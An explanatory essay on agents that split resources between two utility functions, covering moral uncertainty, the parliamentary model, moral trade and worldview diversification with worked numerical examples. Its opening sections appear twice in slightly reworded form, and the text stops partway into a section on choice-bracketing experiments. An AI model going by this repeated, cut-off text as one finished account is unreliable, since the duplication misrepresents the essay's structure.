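# Agents that split resources between two utility functions: waste, exploitability and the case for a single one

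## What does it mean to split resources between two utility functions?

Decision theory usually describes an agent by one standard for ranking outcomes, but some agents have two. A person may take two moral theories seriously without being able to tell which is right, and two owners of one machine may want different things from it. Such an agent can give each standard a fixed share of its money or time and plan with each share separately, as though it were two agents. Critics hold that this wastes resources and invites exploitation, and that an agent who avoids the waste and is rational in the usual sense ends up acting on one standard that combines the two. Defenders answer that separate shares are fair, and that combining the standards requires comparing them, which nobody may know how to do.

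### The basic terms

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) opens with Alice, who has £20. She can spend it on eating out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts, but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Her case, with some invented numbers added, is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

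A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers the option with the higher *expected utility*, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome. Let U1 concern only Alice's evening and assign 1 to a £20 meal, 0.7 to a £10 meal and 0 to staying in. Let U2 count the children protected. If the charity delivers all its nets with probability 0.9 and otherwise none, giving it £20 has an expected U2 of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2.

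An agent is *Bayesian-rational* if she holds probabilities, updates them on evidence by Bayes' rule, and maximises the expectation of one utility function. Suppose Alice cares only about U2 and reads a bad audit of the charity. One in ten sound charities receives such an audit, as do nine in ten failing ones. Her probability that the charity is sound drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the expected U2 of giving drops to 4, and she uses the new figure to decide. A *policy* is a plan that specifies what to do after every possible observation, for example "give if the audit is clean, eat out if it is bad".

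Now let both functions matter to her, and leave the audit aside.

| Policy | Expected U1 | Expected U2 | 6·U1 + U2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat out for £20 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Give £20 to the charity | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Toss a coin between those two | 0.5 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| Spend £10 on each | 0.7 | 3.6 | 7.8 |

The *feasible set* contains every pair of expected utilities that the available policies can reach, and the two middle columns give four of its points. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that is better for at least one of the two functions and worse for neither. Switching from the coin toss to spending £10 on each is a Pareto improvement, since it raises U1 from 0.5 to 0.7 and leaves U2 unchanged. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) calls a policy Pareto-optimal if no change can make it better for one party without making it worse for another. The last column is a *weighted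 sum*, a utility function of the form w1·U1 + w2·U2 with fixed, non-negative weights that are not both zero. Weights of 6 and 1 mean that Alice values her £20 meal as much as the protection of six children, in which case she does best to spend £10 on each.

### Two functions without a common scale

The 6 can't be derived from U1 or U2. Multiplying U2 by 100 and adding 3 wouldn't change any choice made by an Alice who acts on U2 alone. MacAskill and colleagues describe theories of this kind as measurable on an interval scale, meaning that if a function represents the theory, so does that function multiplied by any positive number k and shifted by any constant c. The theory fixes the ratios between differences, for instance that the step from no nets to four is twice the step from no nets to two.

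Inside one function this freedom is harmless. In a sum, the added constant is still harmless because it raises every option by the same amount, but the multiplication can change which option scores highest. If we keep the weights at 6 and 1 but count U2 in units a hundred times smaller, giving the whole £20 now scores 720, against roughly 364 for £10 on each. This reverses Alice's recommended choice even though her two standards are the same.

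Using the word "utils" for the units of both functions can hide the lack of a common scale. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, imagines someone who gives some probability to total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of happiness, and the rest to average utilitarianism, which ranks them by the mean. An act adds 5 utils to total happiness and lowers average happiness by 2, as might happen when a new person is happy but less so than everyone else. If a util counts the same under both theories, the act is worth doing once the probability of total utilitarianism passes about 29%. If average happiness is instead measured in units a tenth of the size, the loss becomes 20 and the threshold rises to 80%.

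Some pairs of theories may share a common unit, and MacAskill and colleagues treat those cases separately. In general, though, Newberry and Ord (2021) report in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* that no method of comparison is widely accepted, and that philosophers still dispute whether such comparisons are possible even in principle. Splitting is attractive here because dividing £20 into two tens requires a view about how much weight each function should get, but no exchange rate between meals and children.

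### Who might split

In the simplest case, Alice is equally unsure between U1 and U2. She can treat each utility function as a *side*, a party with its own aims and a budget of £10, and let each side spend its money as well as it can.

A foundation may face the same doubt. Its trustees might find it plausible that only human welfare matters, but also that the welfare of farmed animals matters a great deal. They could set up a programme with its own budget for each worldview and tell the staff of each to ignore the other, roughly as some large donors do.

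In the third case the sides are real people. Critch and Russell consider an agent that makes decisions for two or more principals with different utility functions, such as two firms that have bought one machine together. A commenter under *A fungibility theorem*, a post about combining values on the forum LessWrong, gave a small example. Two people pool their money for a single lottery ticket, and they would jointly own any prize, which could be a koala, a lemur or a macaw. The first person's utilities for koala, lemur, macaw and nothing are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the second person's are 2, 4, 0 and 1. One ticket has a 20% chance of the koala and 2% each of the lemur and the macaw. Another has no chance of the koala, 30% of the lemur and 4% of the macaw. The first person narrowly prefers the koala ticket (0.66 to 0.64), while the second strongly prefers the lemur ticket (1.86 to 1.24). With equal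 weights, the utilities add up to 2.50 for the lemur ticket and 1.90 for the koala ticket, so the pair buy the lemur ticket. Splitting the money would not help them, because half of it is not enough to buy a ticket.

An appeal to fairness is more natural for the two ticket buyers than for Alice's two sides. The buyers have each put in money, and neither is mistaken about anything. Alice's two sides are rival hypotheses about one question, and she would drop either of them if she learned that it was mistaken.

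### The parliamentary model

People who defend splitting under moral uncertainty often appeal to an idea that Bostrom had been developing with Toby Ord. Each moral theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament, in proportion to the probability that you give the theory. The delegates bargain for one another's support across issues and then vote, and you do what the parliament decides. Simple majority rule would give a theory with 51% of the delegates everything. To avoid this, Bostrom has the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, although the option with the most votes always wins. This belief gives even a large bloc a reason to make concessions. Someone who gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism might live selfishly except for donating some income to research on existential risks. Bostrom calls the model "a kind of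 metaphor" that is probably not exactly correct and is somewhat under-determined.

Newberry and Ord formalise the idea with the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% probability to the view that only human welfare counts, 30% to the view that vertebrates count as well, 10% to the view that all animals count, and 20% to an absolute ban on pork. The pie is best for her own welfare, so the largest bloc favours it. Delegates from the other three views all want to stop the pie, and those who count all animals also want to stop the linguine. Newberry and Ord therefore expect the bargaining to end at the curry, which no delegate strongly opposes. No one compares the stakes on one theory with the stakes on another. A theory's power depends only on its probability, so a theory on which every issue has enormous stakes gets no extra influence.

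The delegates in Kira's parliament trade until they reach an option that most of them can live with. Plain splitting involves no such trading, and giving 40% of a dinner to one theory and 30% to the next would not satisfy the view that bans pork. Splitting is closer to a parliament in which each party takes its share of the budget and stops negotiating with the others. Trading has limits too. Newberry and Ord concede that if the parliament meets afresh for each small decision, it can choose a series of acts that every theory ranks below some other series. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) applies bargaining theory to the parliamentary proposal.

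### The exchange of 2011

The comments on a 2011 LessWrong post, *Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism*, contain a short version of the argument over whether to split resources between two utility functions or use a single one. The post discusses calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous stake. In its main example, a project lowers existential risk by only 10⁻⁵, but with 10²⁵ years of healthy life at stake, the expected gain is 10²⁰ years, far more than any ordinary charity can offer. One commenter complained that once he took such calculations seriously, they could easily outweigh all his nearer goals.

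As a solution, another commenter suggested assigning probability one half to a bounded utility function, U1, and one half to an unbounded one, U2. The commenter saw that averaging them would not help, because the average is still unbounded. If U1 can never exceed 1,000, it can never add more than 500 to the average, while a U2 value of 10²⁰ adds half of 10²⁰. So the commenter cited Bostrom and Ord's method and concluded that one should spend roughly half of one's time and resources on what is best under U1 and half on what is best under U2. U1's share of the budget then stays the same however large the values of U2 become.

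Someone asked why U1 should get only half of the resources. If U2 assigns infinite value to some outcome, then even a tiny probability of handing control to the U2 side has infinite expected value under U2, so U1 can have nearly everything. The reply was that, by this reasoning, U2 needs no budget at all, since there is always some minute chance of an angel forcing the agent to do what U2 recommends. U2 would then have no effect on the decision. I think this is a fair warning about infinite utilities, but it doesn't apply to a U2 whose values are merely very large.

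## What does it mean to split resources between two utility functions?

Decision theory usually describes an agent by one standard for ranking outcomes, but some agents have two. A person may take two moral theories seriously without being able to tell which is right, and two owners of one machine may want different things from it. Such an agent can give each standard a fixed share of its money or time and plan with each share separately, as though it were two agents. Critics argue that this wastes resources and invites exploitation, and that an agent who avoids the waste and is rational in the usual sense acts on one standard that combines the two. Defenders answer that separate shares are fair, and that combining the standards requires comparing them in a way that nobody may know how to do.

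### The basic terms

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) opens with Alice, who has £20. She can spend it on eating out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts, but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Her case, with some invented numbers, is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers the option with the higher *expected utility*, which is the average of these numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome. Let U1 depend only on Alice's evening and be 1 for a £20 meal, 0.7 for a £10 meal and 0 for staying in. Let U2 be the number of children protected. If the charity delivers all its nets with probability 0.9 and otherwise none, giving it £20 has an expected U2 of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2.

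An agent is *Bayesian-rational* if she holds probabilities, updates them on evidence by Bayes' rule, and maximises the expectation of one utility function. Suppose Alice cares only about U2 and reads a bad audit of the charity. One in ten sound charities and nine in ten failing ones receive an audit like this. Her probability that the charity is sound drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the expected U2 of giving drops to 4, and she bases her decision on the new figure. A *policy* is a plan for what to do after every possible observation, such as "give if the audit is clean, eat out if it is bad".

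Now let both functions matter to her, and leave the audit aside.

| Policy | Expected U1 | Expected U2 | 6·U1 + U2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat out for £20 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Give £20 to the charity | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Toss a coin between those two | 0.5 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| Spend £10 on each | 0.7 | 3.6 | 7.8 |

The *feasible set* contains every pair of expected utilities that the available policies can reach, and the two middle columns give four of its points. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that is better for at least one of the two functions and worse for neither. Switching from the coin toss to spending £10 on each is a Pareto improvement, because U1 rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and U2 stays the same. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, call a policy Pareto-optimal if no change to it would make one party better off without making another worse off. The last column gives a *weighted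 sum*, a utility function of the form w1·U1 + w2·U2 with fixed, non-negative weights that are not both zero. With weights of 6 and 1, Alice values her £20 meal as much as protecting six children, and spending £10 on each is the best of the four policies for her.

### Two functions without a common scale

Neither U1 nor U2 determines the 6. An Alice who acts on U2 alone would make exactly the same choices if we multiplied U2 by 100 and added 3. MacAskill and colleagues describe theories of this kind as measurable on an interval scale. If a function represents the theory, so does that function multiplied by any positive number k and shifted by any constant c. The theory fixes only the ratios between differences, for instance that the step from no nets to four is twice the step from no nets to two.

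This freedom is harmless within one function. Adding a constant is also harmless in a sum, because it raises every option's score by the same amount. But multiplying one of the functions can change which option scores highest. If the weights stay at 6 and 1 but U2 is multiplied by 100, giving the whole £20 scores 720, against roughly 364 for £10 on each. This reverses the recommended choice, although neither of Alice's two standards has changed.

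Calling the units of both functions "utils" can hide the lack of a common scale. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, imagines someone who gives some probability to total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of happiness, and the rest to average utilitarianism, which ranks them by the mean. An act adds 5 utils to total happiness and lowers average happiness by 2, as might happen when a new person is happy but less so than everyone else. If a util counts the same in both theories, the act is worth doing once the probability of total utilitarianism passes about 29%. Measuring average happiness in units a tenth of the size changes the loss to 20 and raises the threshold to 80%.

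Some pairs of theories may come with a common unit, and MacAskill and colleagues treat those cases separately. But in general, *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) reports that no method of comparison is widely accepted, and that philosophers still dispute whether such comparisons are possible even in principle. Splitting is attractive here because dividing £20 into two tens requires a view about how much weight each function should get, but no exchange rate between meals and children.

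### Who might split

In the simplest case, Alice is equally unsure between U1 and U2. She can give £10 to each *side*, meaning each utility function treated as a party with its own aims and budget, and plan how to spend each £10 separately.

A foundation may face the same doubt with more money to spend. Its trustees might find it plausible that only human welfare matters, but also that the welfare of farmed animals matters a great deal. They could set up a budget for each worldview and tell the staff of each programme to ignore the other, roughly as some large donors do.

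In the third case the sides are real people. Critch and Russell consider an agent that makes decisions on behalf of two or more principals with different utility functions, such as two firms that have bought one machine together. A commenter on *A fungibility theorem*, a post about combining values on the forum LessWrong, gave a small example. Two people pool their money for a single lottery ticket. The possible prizes are a koala, a lemur and a macaw, and they would own any prize jointly. The first person's utilities for koala, lemur, macaw and nothing are 3, 2, 1 and 0; the second person's are 2, 4, 0 and 1. One ticket has a 20% chance of the koala and 2% each of the lemur and the macaw. Another has no chance of the koala, 30% of the lemur and 4% of the macaw. The first person narrowly prefers the koala ticket (0.66 to 0.64), while the second strongly prefers the lemur ticket (1.86 to 1.24).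 With equal weights the sums are 2.50 for the lemur ticket and 1.90 for the koala ticket, so the pair buy the lemur ticket. Splitting the money would not help them, because half of it is not enough to buy a ticket.

Fairness is a more natural reason to split resources between the two ticket buyers than between Alice's two sides. The buyers have each put in money, and neither is mistaken about anything. Alice's sides are rival hypotheses about one question, and she would drop one if she learned that it was mistaken.

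### The parliamentary model

The best-known scheme for sharing influence between moral theories is one that Bostrom developed with Toby Ord. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament, in proportion to the probability that you give the theory. The delegates bargain for one another's support across issues and then vote, and you do what the parliament decides. Simple majority rule would give a theory with 51% of the delegates everything, so Bostrom has the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. This gives even a large bloc a reason to make concessions, though in fact the option with the most votes always wins. If you give egoism 90% and total utilitarianism 10%, you might live selfishly except for donating some income to research on existential risks. Bostrom calls the scheme "a kind of metaphor" and says it is probably not exactly correct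 and is somewhat under-determined.

Newberry and Ord develop the idea more fully with the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% probability to the view that only human welfare counts, 30% to the view that vertebrates count as well, 10% to the view that all animals count, and 20% to an absolute ban on pork. The pie is best for her own welfare, and the largest bloc favours it. Delegates for the other three views want to block it, and those who count clams also want to block the linguine, so Newberry and Ord expect the bargaining to end at the curry, which no delegate strongly opposes. No one compares the stakes on one theory with those on another. A theory's overall influence depends only on its probability, so it doesn't grow if the theory assigns enormous stakes to every issue.

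A dinner that is 40% pork pie would not satisfy the view that bans pork, so the delegates in Kira's parliament trade until they reach an option they can accept. Plain splitting is closer to a parliament in which each party spends its share of the budget without negotiating with the others. Trading has limits too. Newberry and Ord concede that if the parliament meets afresh for each small decision, it can choose a series of acts that every theory ranks below some other series. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) examines the parliamentary model using bargaining theory.

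### The exchange of 2011

The comments on a 2011 LessWrong post, *Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism*, contain a compact version of the argument between splitting resources and using a single utility function. The post is about calculations in which a tiny probability multiplies an enormous stake. In its main example, a project lowers existential risk by only 10⁻⁵, but with 10²⁵ years of healthy life at stake, its expected value is 10²⁰ years, far more than any ordinary charity can offer. One commenter complained that such expected values could easily outweigh every nearer goal.

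As a solution, another commenter proposed giving probability one half to a bounded utility function, U1, and one half to an unbounded one, U2. The commenter saw that averaging them would not help, because the average is still unbounded. If U1 can never exceed 1,000, it contributes at most 500 to the average, which is negligible next to half of a U2 value of 10²⁰. The commenter therefore cited Bostrom and Ord's method and concluded that one should spend roughly half of one's time and resources on what U1 recommends and half on what U2 recommends. That way, U1's share of the budget stays the same however large the values in U2 become.

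Someone asked why U1 should get only half the resources. If U2 assigns infinite value to some outcome, even a tiny probability of handing control to the U2 side has infinite value under U2, so U1 can have nearly everything. The reply was that by this reasoning U2 needs no budget at all, since there is always some minute chance that an angel will force the agent to do what U2 recommends. This is a fair warning about infinite utilities, but it does not apply to a U2 whose values are merely very large.

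The objection that held up was that an agent split between two utility functions can waste resources. Buying an Xbox might serve U1, and throwing it away might then serve U2, so the agent would spend the money for nothing. "To avoid such wastes, your behavior must be Bayesian-rational," the objector wrote, which means that some third utility function, U3, must govern it. The objector had argued earlier, on a mailing list, that U3 has to be a linear combination of U1 and U2 if the agent wants Pareto-optimality. On this view, the two sides should bargain only once, at the start, to set coefficients that never change afterward.

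The proposer conceded that an even split cannot be right for arbitrary U1 and U2, and that in principle bargaining only determines the coefficients. But that is hard to apply in practice. If the two functions are largely independent, so that spending on one neither helps nor harms the other, and each further pound does less good than the last, then an equal split seemed to the proposer fair and practical, perhaps with a few Pareto improvements to remove any noticeable waste. The proposer also wondered whether the original coefficients should still bind an agent who later realises that the bargain rested on a poor understanding of what was feasible.

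The Xbox breaks the first of those conditions. So does a puzzle that another commenter in the thread posed for the parliamentary model. An agent is certain that the only thing of value is whether a light bulb is on or off. It gives "on" a 60% chance of being right and "off" 40%, and it has endless opportunities to flip the switch. Dividing the time in proportion leaves the bulb on 60% of the time, while maximizing a sum weighted by those probabilities leaves it on permanently. If flipping uses no resources, neither policy is wasteful, because every minute taken from one setting goes to the other. Avoiding waste is therefore not enough to justify a single function here, and sharing has to be justified by something like fairness to the 40% view.

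### Splitting and ordinary diversification

A donor with a single utility function will often spread money over two causes when returns diminish, so spreading alone does not show that an agent is splitting resources between two utility functions. Suppose a donor's utility function is a√x + b√y, where x and y are the sums given to two causes, and a and b measure how effective money is in each. Because of the square roots, each further pound given to a cause achieves less than the last. The donor does best when the last pound given to each cause achieves the same amount, which happens when the first cause gets a share of a²/(a² + b²). If a and b are equal, each cause gets half, as it would from an agent that splits its money equally between two utility functions.

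The two donors behave differently when opportunities change. If *a* doubles, the donor with one function moves to 80% on the first cause, while the splitter stays at half. If returns do not diminish, as is roughly true for gifts too small to affect a cause's needs, the donor with one function gives everything to the better cause. *A fungibility theorem* recommends this to small philanthropists, with a number of caveats.

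A second puzzle from the 2011 thread concerns a person who gives 50% to egoism and 50% to utilitarianism and has been dividing resources evenly. Omega, an imaginary being of great power, cuts the person's ability to affect their own happiness by a factor of one hundred trillion. Should the person keep dividing resources evenly? With the square-root function above and a equal to b beforehand, the egoist share falls to about one part in 10²⁸, while under splitting it stays at half. Egoism alone gives no reason to give up resources, because dividing every possible gain by the same factor doesn't change how it ranks the options. Anyone who thinks resources should shift to utilitarianism is comparing the sizes of gains on the two functions, which splitting was meant to avoid.

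## How do two separate plans waste resources?

An agent that buys an Xbox for one side and throws it away for the other has obviously wasted the money. Most of the waste from separate plans is harder to spot, because neither side touches anything the other has paid for. Both sides may pass up a project that both value, or each may spend money in situations where the other would have benefited much more from it. A Pareto improvement exists in all of these cases, but a side that plans only with its own share has no reason to look for it.

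### Undoing the other side's work

In the light-bulb puzzle from the comments on *Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism*, giving the "on" side its 60% of the time wastes nothing as long as flips are free. Suppose each flip costs £1. Every morning the "on" side pays to switch the bulb on, and later the "off" side pays to switch it off, so the bulb is on for 60% of each day. Over ten days they pay for twenty flips. If they left the bulb on for six days and then off for four, each side would get the same share of the time for two flips, saving £18.

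Losing the £18 matters only if at least one side cares, even a little, about something else the money could buy. The agent in the puzzle is certain that only the bulb matters, so anything good for one side is bad for the other, and no policy, even burning money, allows a Pareto improvement.

### Projects that neither side funds alone

Real opponents usually care about something besides their dispute. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two colleagues who disagree about a gun-control bill. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that opposes the bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that supports it, so their gifts would roughly cancel out. Both also think well of Oxfam, although each would rather give to their own campaign. They prefer $2,000 for Oxfam to $1,000 for each side, so they agree to send all the money there.

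The deal also works when the sums are unequal. If Christopher were planning to give $10,000, they could each redirect $1,000 and he could still give $9,000 to his campaign. The deal can also work when they disagree about the facts. If each believes that their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each thinks that the two $1,000 gifts together do as much good as an unopposed $500 for their own campaign. The deal would instead send $2,000 to Oxfam, so Ord calculates that they should make it if a dollar for Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as a dollar for their own campaigners. More generally, if each thinks their own side is k times as effective, the threshold is (1 − 1/k)/2. This is zero when the campaigns are evenly matched, and it approaches one half as k grows, because the opponent's money does less damage.

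A threshold of one half also applies when the two sides don't conflict. With constant returns, a joint project is worth funding if each side finds it more than half as good as its own favourite. Imagine a foundation that gives $100 to a side concerned with people and $100 to a side concerned with farmed animals. Each side's favourite project produces 10 units of what it values per $100, and nothing for the other side. A third project, perhaps one that prevents disease on farms, produces 6 units for each side per $100. Neither side would choose it alone, because 6 is less than 10. But if both sides paid for it, the $200 would produce 12 units for each instead of 10.

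Some joint projects need a further arrangement before both sides will accept them. Ord imagines two people who could spend a Sunday working on separate projects or together on one of them. They would achieve more together, but each would slightly prefer working alone to helping with the other's project. Suppose working separately is worth 10 to each of them, and working together is worth 18 to the person whose project they choose and 9 to the other. Neither joint plan is a Pareto improvement on working separately. But tossing a coin to choose the project gives each of them an expected 13.5, and any lottery that gives each project a probability above one ninth is better in expectation for both than working alone. Ord adds that they could alternate if the opportunity arose every week, or that the person whose project they choose could redirect some donations to a charity the other prefers.

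Ord considers insufficient trust the main practical obstacle to such deals. Each party has to know that the other will keep the agreement and would not have done the same thing anyway. These problems are smaller for a single agent who controls both budgets and can see both plans. Ord gives the example of Alex, who would love to fly from Boston to Paris but stays home because of the carbon emissions. A friend suggests that he fly and pay to offset twice the emissions, which is better both for Alex and for the climate. Alex only had to think of this deal, so he had less excuse for missing it than two strangers might have.

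### Spending at unequal exchange rates

Resources can also go to waste when the sides aren't in conflict and have no joint project to fund. Ord describes websites that helped American voters exchange votes in the presidential elections of 2000 and 2004. In his example, a voter in a safe state prefers Gore to Nader to Bush, and a voter in a swing state prefers Nader to Gore to Bush. A vote for Gore is worth more in the swing state, where it could affect who wins, but a vote for Nader is worth the same in either state because he needs 5% of the vote to qualify for federal funding. If the two voters swap, Gore's chances improve and Nader's vote total stays the same.

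Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, finds a similar problem in charitable budgets. Worldview diversification means dividing a budget among several outlooks on what matters. In the simple version, a foundation spends a fixed amount on each cause every year. Sempere calls the causes green and red and works out their relative value from the foundation's grants. Suppose it funds a grant worth 10 greens over an equally expensive one worth 2 reds, and a grant worth 3 reds over an equally expensive one worth 5 greens. If it always chooses the more valuable grant, one green must be worth between 0.2 and 0.6 reds. The next year, green has worse opportunities and red has better ones, but the budgets stay the same. The foundation might now fund a grant worth 2 greens over an equally expensive one worth 4 reds. That would make a green worth more than 2 reds,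 which contradicts the previous year's range.

A foundation that splits its money because it can't compare the causes could deny that its grants reflect any comparison. But that doesn't answer the second part of Sempere's argument, which is that the foundation could get more of both by moving money from red to green in the first year and from green to red in the second.

Suppose the foundation has $100 a year. A dollar spent on green yields 3 units in year 1 and 1 unit in year 2, while a dollar spent on red yields 1 unit in year 1 and 3 units in year 2.

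| Policy | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 to each side every year | 150 green, 50 red | 50 green, 150 red | 200 green, 200 red |
| All to green, then all to red | 300 green | 300 red | 300 green, 300 red |

Moving a dollar from red to green in year 1 loses 1 unit of red and gains 3 units of green. Moving a dollar from green to red in year 2 loses 1 unit of green and gains 3 units of red. Together, the two moves gain each side 2 units, and the foundation can make fifty such pairs of moves. It can do this without deciding how much a unit of green is worth in units of red.

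In general, to avoid this waste, the agent must be able to trade one side's gain for the other's at the same rate in every use of resources. Suppose one more dollar in use i yields either gᵢ units of green or rᵢ units of red. Giving up one unit of red there then yields gᵢ/rᵢ units of green. If this ratio is higher in use i than in use j, the agent can move a dollar from red to green in i and make up red's loss by moving rᵢ/rⱼ dollars from green to red in j. Red is unchanged, and green gains gᵢ − gⱼ·rᵢ/rⱼ, which is positive. In the example, moving one dollar from red to green in year 1 and a third of a dollar from green to red in year 2 gains 2⅔ units of green without reducing red.

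The agent can keep making such exchanges until the ratios are equal or one side has no money left to move. In the better policy above, the ratio is still 3 in year 1 and 1/3 in year 2, but green already has all the money in year 1, which favours it, and red has all the money in year 2. The ratios can therefore stay unequal when one side gets all the money for some use, provided that the ratios for uses funded only by green are at least as high as those for uses funded only by red.

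The example assumes that each side cares only about its total over the two years. A side that wants steady results would gain less from the move. Suppose each side's utility is the square root of what it gets in year 1 plus the square root of what it gets in year 2. The even split then gives each side √150 + √50, or about 19.3, while giving everything to one side at a time gives each only √300, or about 17.3. The best equal treatment gives green $75 in year 1 and $25 in year 2, with the reverse for red, and each side has a utility of exactly 20. The even split still wastes about 3%, compared with a third in the original example.

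Much of the problem comes from fixing the budgets year by year. If red can save its $50 from year 1, it has $100 to spend in year 2 and gets 300 units. If green can borrow $50 against its year 2 budget, without interest, it also gets 300. Green could borrow from red, which would be a trade between the sides, or from a bank. Saving and borrowing don't help when the rates differ between kinds of resource. Suppose the foundation has $100 that yields 3 green or 1 red per dollar, and 100 hours of staff time that yield 1 green or 3 red per hour. Giving each side half the money and half the time produces 200 of each, but spending all the money on green and all the time on red would produce 300 of each.

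Drawing lots between the sides is no better than dividing the money. Sempere suspects that the same flaw affects the sortition model, in which someone who gives a moral theory 20% probability follows it in a randomly chosen 20% of cases. If the foundation tossed a fair coin each year to decide which side controlled the whole $100, green would be as likely to get the money in a bad year for green as in a good one. Each side could therefore expect 200 units over the two years, the same as from the even split.

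### When splitting wastes nothing

Alice's choice with her £20 involves none of this waste. She has one sum to spend on one occasion, and her dinner and the charity don't affect each other. She can give more to one side only by taking money from the other, whether she splits the money £19 and £1 or £10 each. If U1 depends only on the money x that its side spends, U2 depends only on the remaining £20 − x, and more money is always better for both, no division is a Pareto improvement on any other.

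Choosing the division at random could still be better for both sides if returns increase with scale. Suppose each side's utility is the square of its share of the budget. An even split gives each side a quarter of the utility it would get from the whole budget, while tossing a coin for the whole budget gives each an expected half. The two people who pooled their money for a lottery ticket had a simple version of this problem, since half a ticket was worth nothing to either of them. With constant or diminishing returns, tossing a coin offers no such gain.

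The 2011 thread attaches two conditions to an even split, independence and diminishing returns. Independence rules out spillovers and diminishing returns rule out gains from tossing a coin, so an even split that meets both wastes nothing when one resource is divided once. It can still waste resources over several years. The square-root version of the green and red example meets both conditions, yet an even split leaves both sides worse off than they could be. The waste depends on whether the two sides' good years coincide. If a dollar does twice as much for both green and red in year 1 as in year 2, the exchange rate between them is the same in both years, and an even split wastes nothing.

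### The cost of finding improvements

Sempere concedes that finding the improvements takes research, which could cost more than it gains. He doubts that this applies to Open Philanthropy, the large foundation he has in mind, because it has tens of billions of dollars and he thinks better estimates would cost less than $10 million. In the green and red example, research could use up nearly a third of the two-year budget and still leave both sides better off. A person giving away a few hundred pounds has much less to gain from such research.

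The quality of the estimates is a more serious difficulty. Sempere's impression is that estimation is fairly advanced for global health, only beginning for animal welfare, and very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future. He recommends more research on the relative value of different causes. In the two-year example, however, the foundation only has to know how each cause's opportunities this year compare with its opportunities next year. It might know that this year's opportunities in chicken welfare are unusually good even if it has no idea how to weigh chickens against children.

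The foundation also has to decide what to do in year 1 before it knows the rates for year 2. Suppose each year is equally likely to have the rates of year 1 or the rates of year 2, independently of the year before. If the foundation always gives the whole $100 to the side with the better year, each side can expect 300 units over two years, compared with 200 from an even split. Before either year's rates are known, this policy is a Pareto improvement in expected utility. But there is a one in four chance that both years favour green, and then red gets nothing.

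Sempere considers letting the two sides trade or agree on a fixed exchange rate in advance, either of which could remove the waste. He objects that the resulting rate would depend on arbitrary things, such as how stubbornly each side negotiates. He suspects that a funder would often do better to ask itself directly how much it values the different outcomes.

### Nelson's repair

*Making the Best of Incomparable Utility Functions* (Nelson 2008) proposes a way to get an exchange rate without negotiating or comparing the outcomes directly. In its example, an agent thinks the world is equally likely to contain a small number of people or a much larger number. The agent has no intuitive way to compare utilities across the two cases, so as a "muddled compromise" it spends half its resources on what is best if the population is small and half on what is best if it is large.

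Nelson takes this split as the starting point and looks for a scale that would justify it. Write W for the large world, w for the small one and s for the state that the agent's actions bring about. The agent multiplies each utility function by a positive number, and adds a constant if it likes, to get a new function U′. It chooses the numbers so that the present half-and-half split maximises

EU′(s) = P(W)·U′(s|W) + P(w)·U′(s|w).

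(The multiplication sign between the two terms in the post seems to be a mistake for a plus sign.) From then on, the agent keeps the new scales and maximises this sum in every decision.

The agent can now evaluate actions that help in both worlds, and actions that help in one but do harm in the other. In the earlier foundation example, the scales that justify an even split count a unit for people and a unit for animals equally. The joint project then scores 12 per $100 against 10 for either favourite, so the foundation funds it. The agent can also respond to evidence about which world is real. If returns follow a square root in both worlds and the probability of the large world rises from 50% to 80%, the agent should put about 94% of its resources into the large world. Matching the budget to the probabilities would put only 80% there.

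In a comment on the post, Michael Vassar called this a generally poor solution because it recommends radically different behaviour depending on how one bundles actions. In the green and red example, suppose the foundation sets its scales by year 1 alone. A dollar that year buys 3 green or 1 red, so the even split is optimal only if one red counts for as much as three greens. With these weights, every split in year 1 is equally good, including the even one. But in year 2 a dollar for red scores 9 and a dollar for green scores 1, so red gets everything. If the foundation sets its scales by year 2 instead, green gets everything in year 1. If it treats the two years as one bundle, a dollar spread evenly over them buys 2 units of either good, so green and red count equally.

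| Basis for the scales | Weight of green : red | Total green | Total red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 alone | 1 : 3 | 150 | 350 |
| Year 2 alone | 3 : 1 | 350 | 150 |
| Both years together | 1 : 1 | 300 | 300 |

None of these outcomes leaves a Pareto improvement available, so the repair removes the waste. However, only the last is better for both sides than the 200 of each that they get from splitting. In his reply to Vassar, Nelson admitted that the results also depend on when the agent adopts the rule, but maintained that the rule still tends to dominate the original split. That seems too optimistic if the agent adopts it in an unusual year. The thread ends with Nelson asking Vassar whether there is a better general solution when the reasons for the original split are inaccessible or nonexistent.

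### Experiments on separate evaluation

Economic experiments show that when people evaluate related choices one at a time, decisions that are each sensible alone can add up to a result the person would reject. These experiments concern one person's choices and don't test agents with two utility functions.

*Revealing Choice Bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2020) reproduces the best-known example, which comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981). Their subjects saw two decisions together and made a choice in each.

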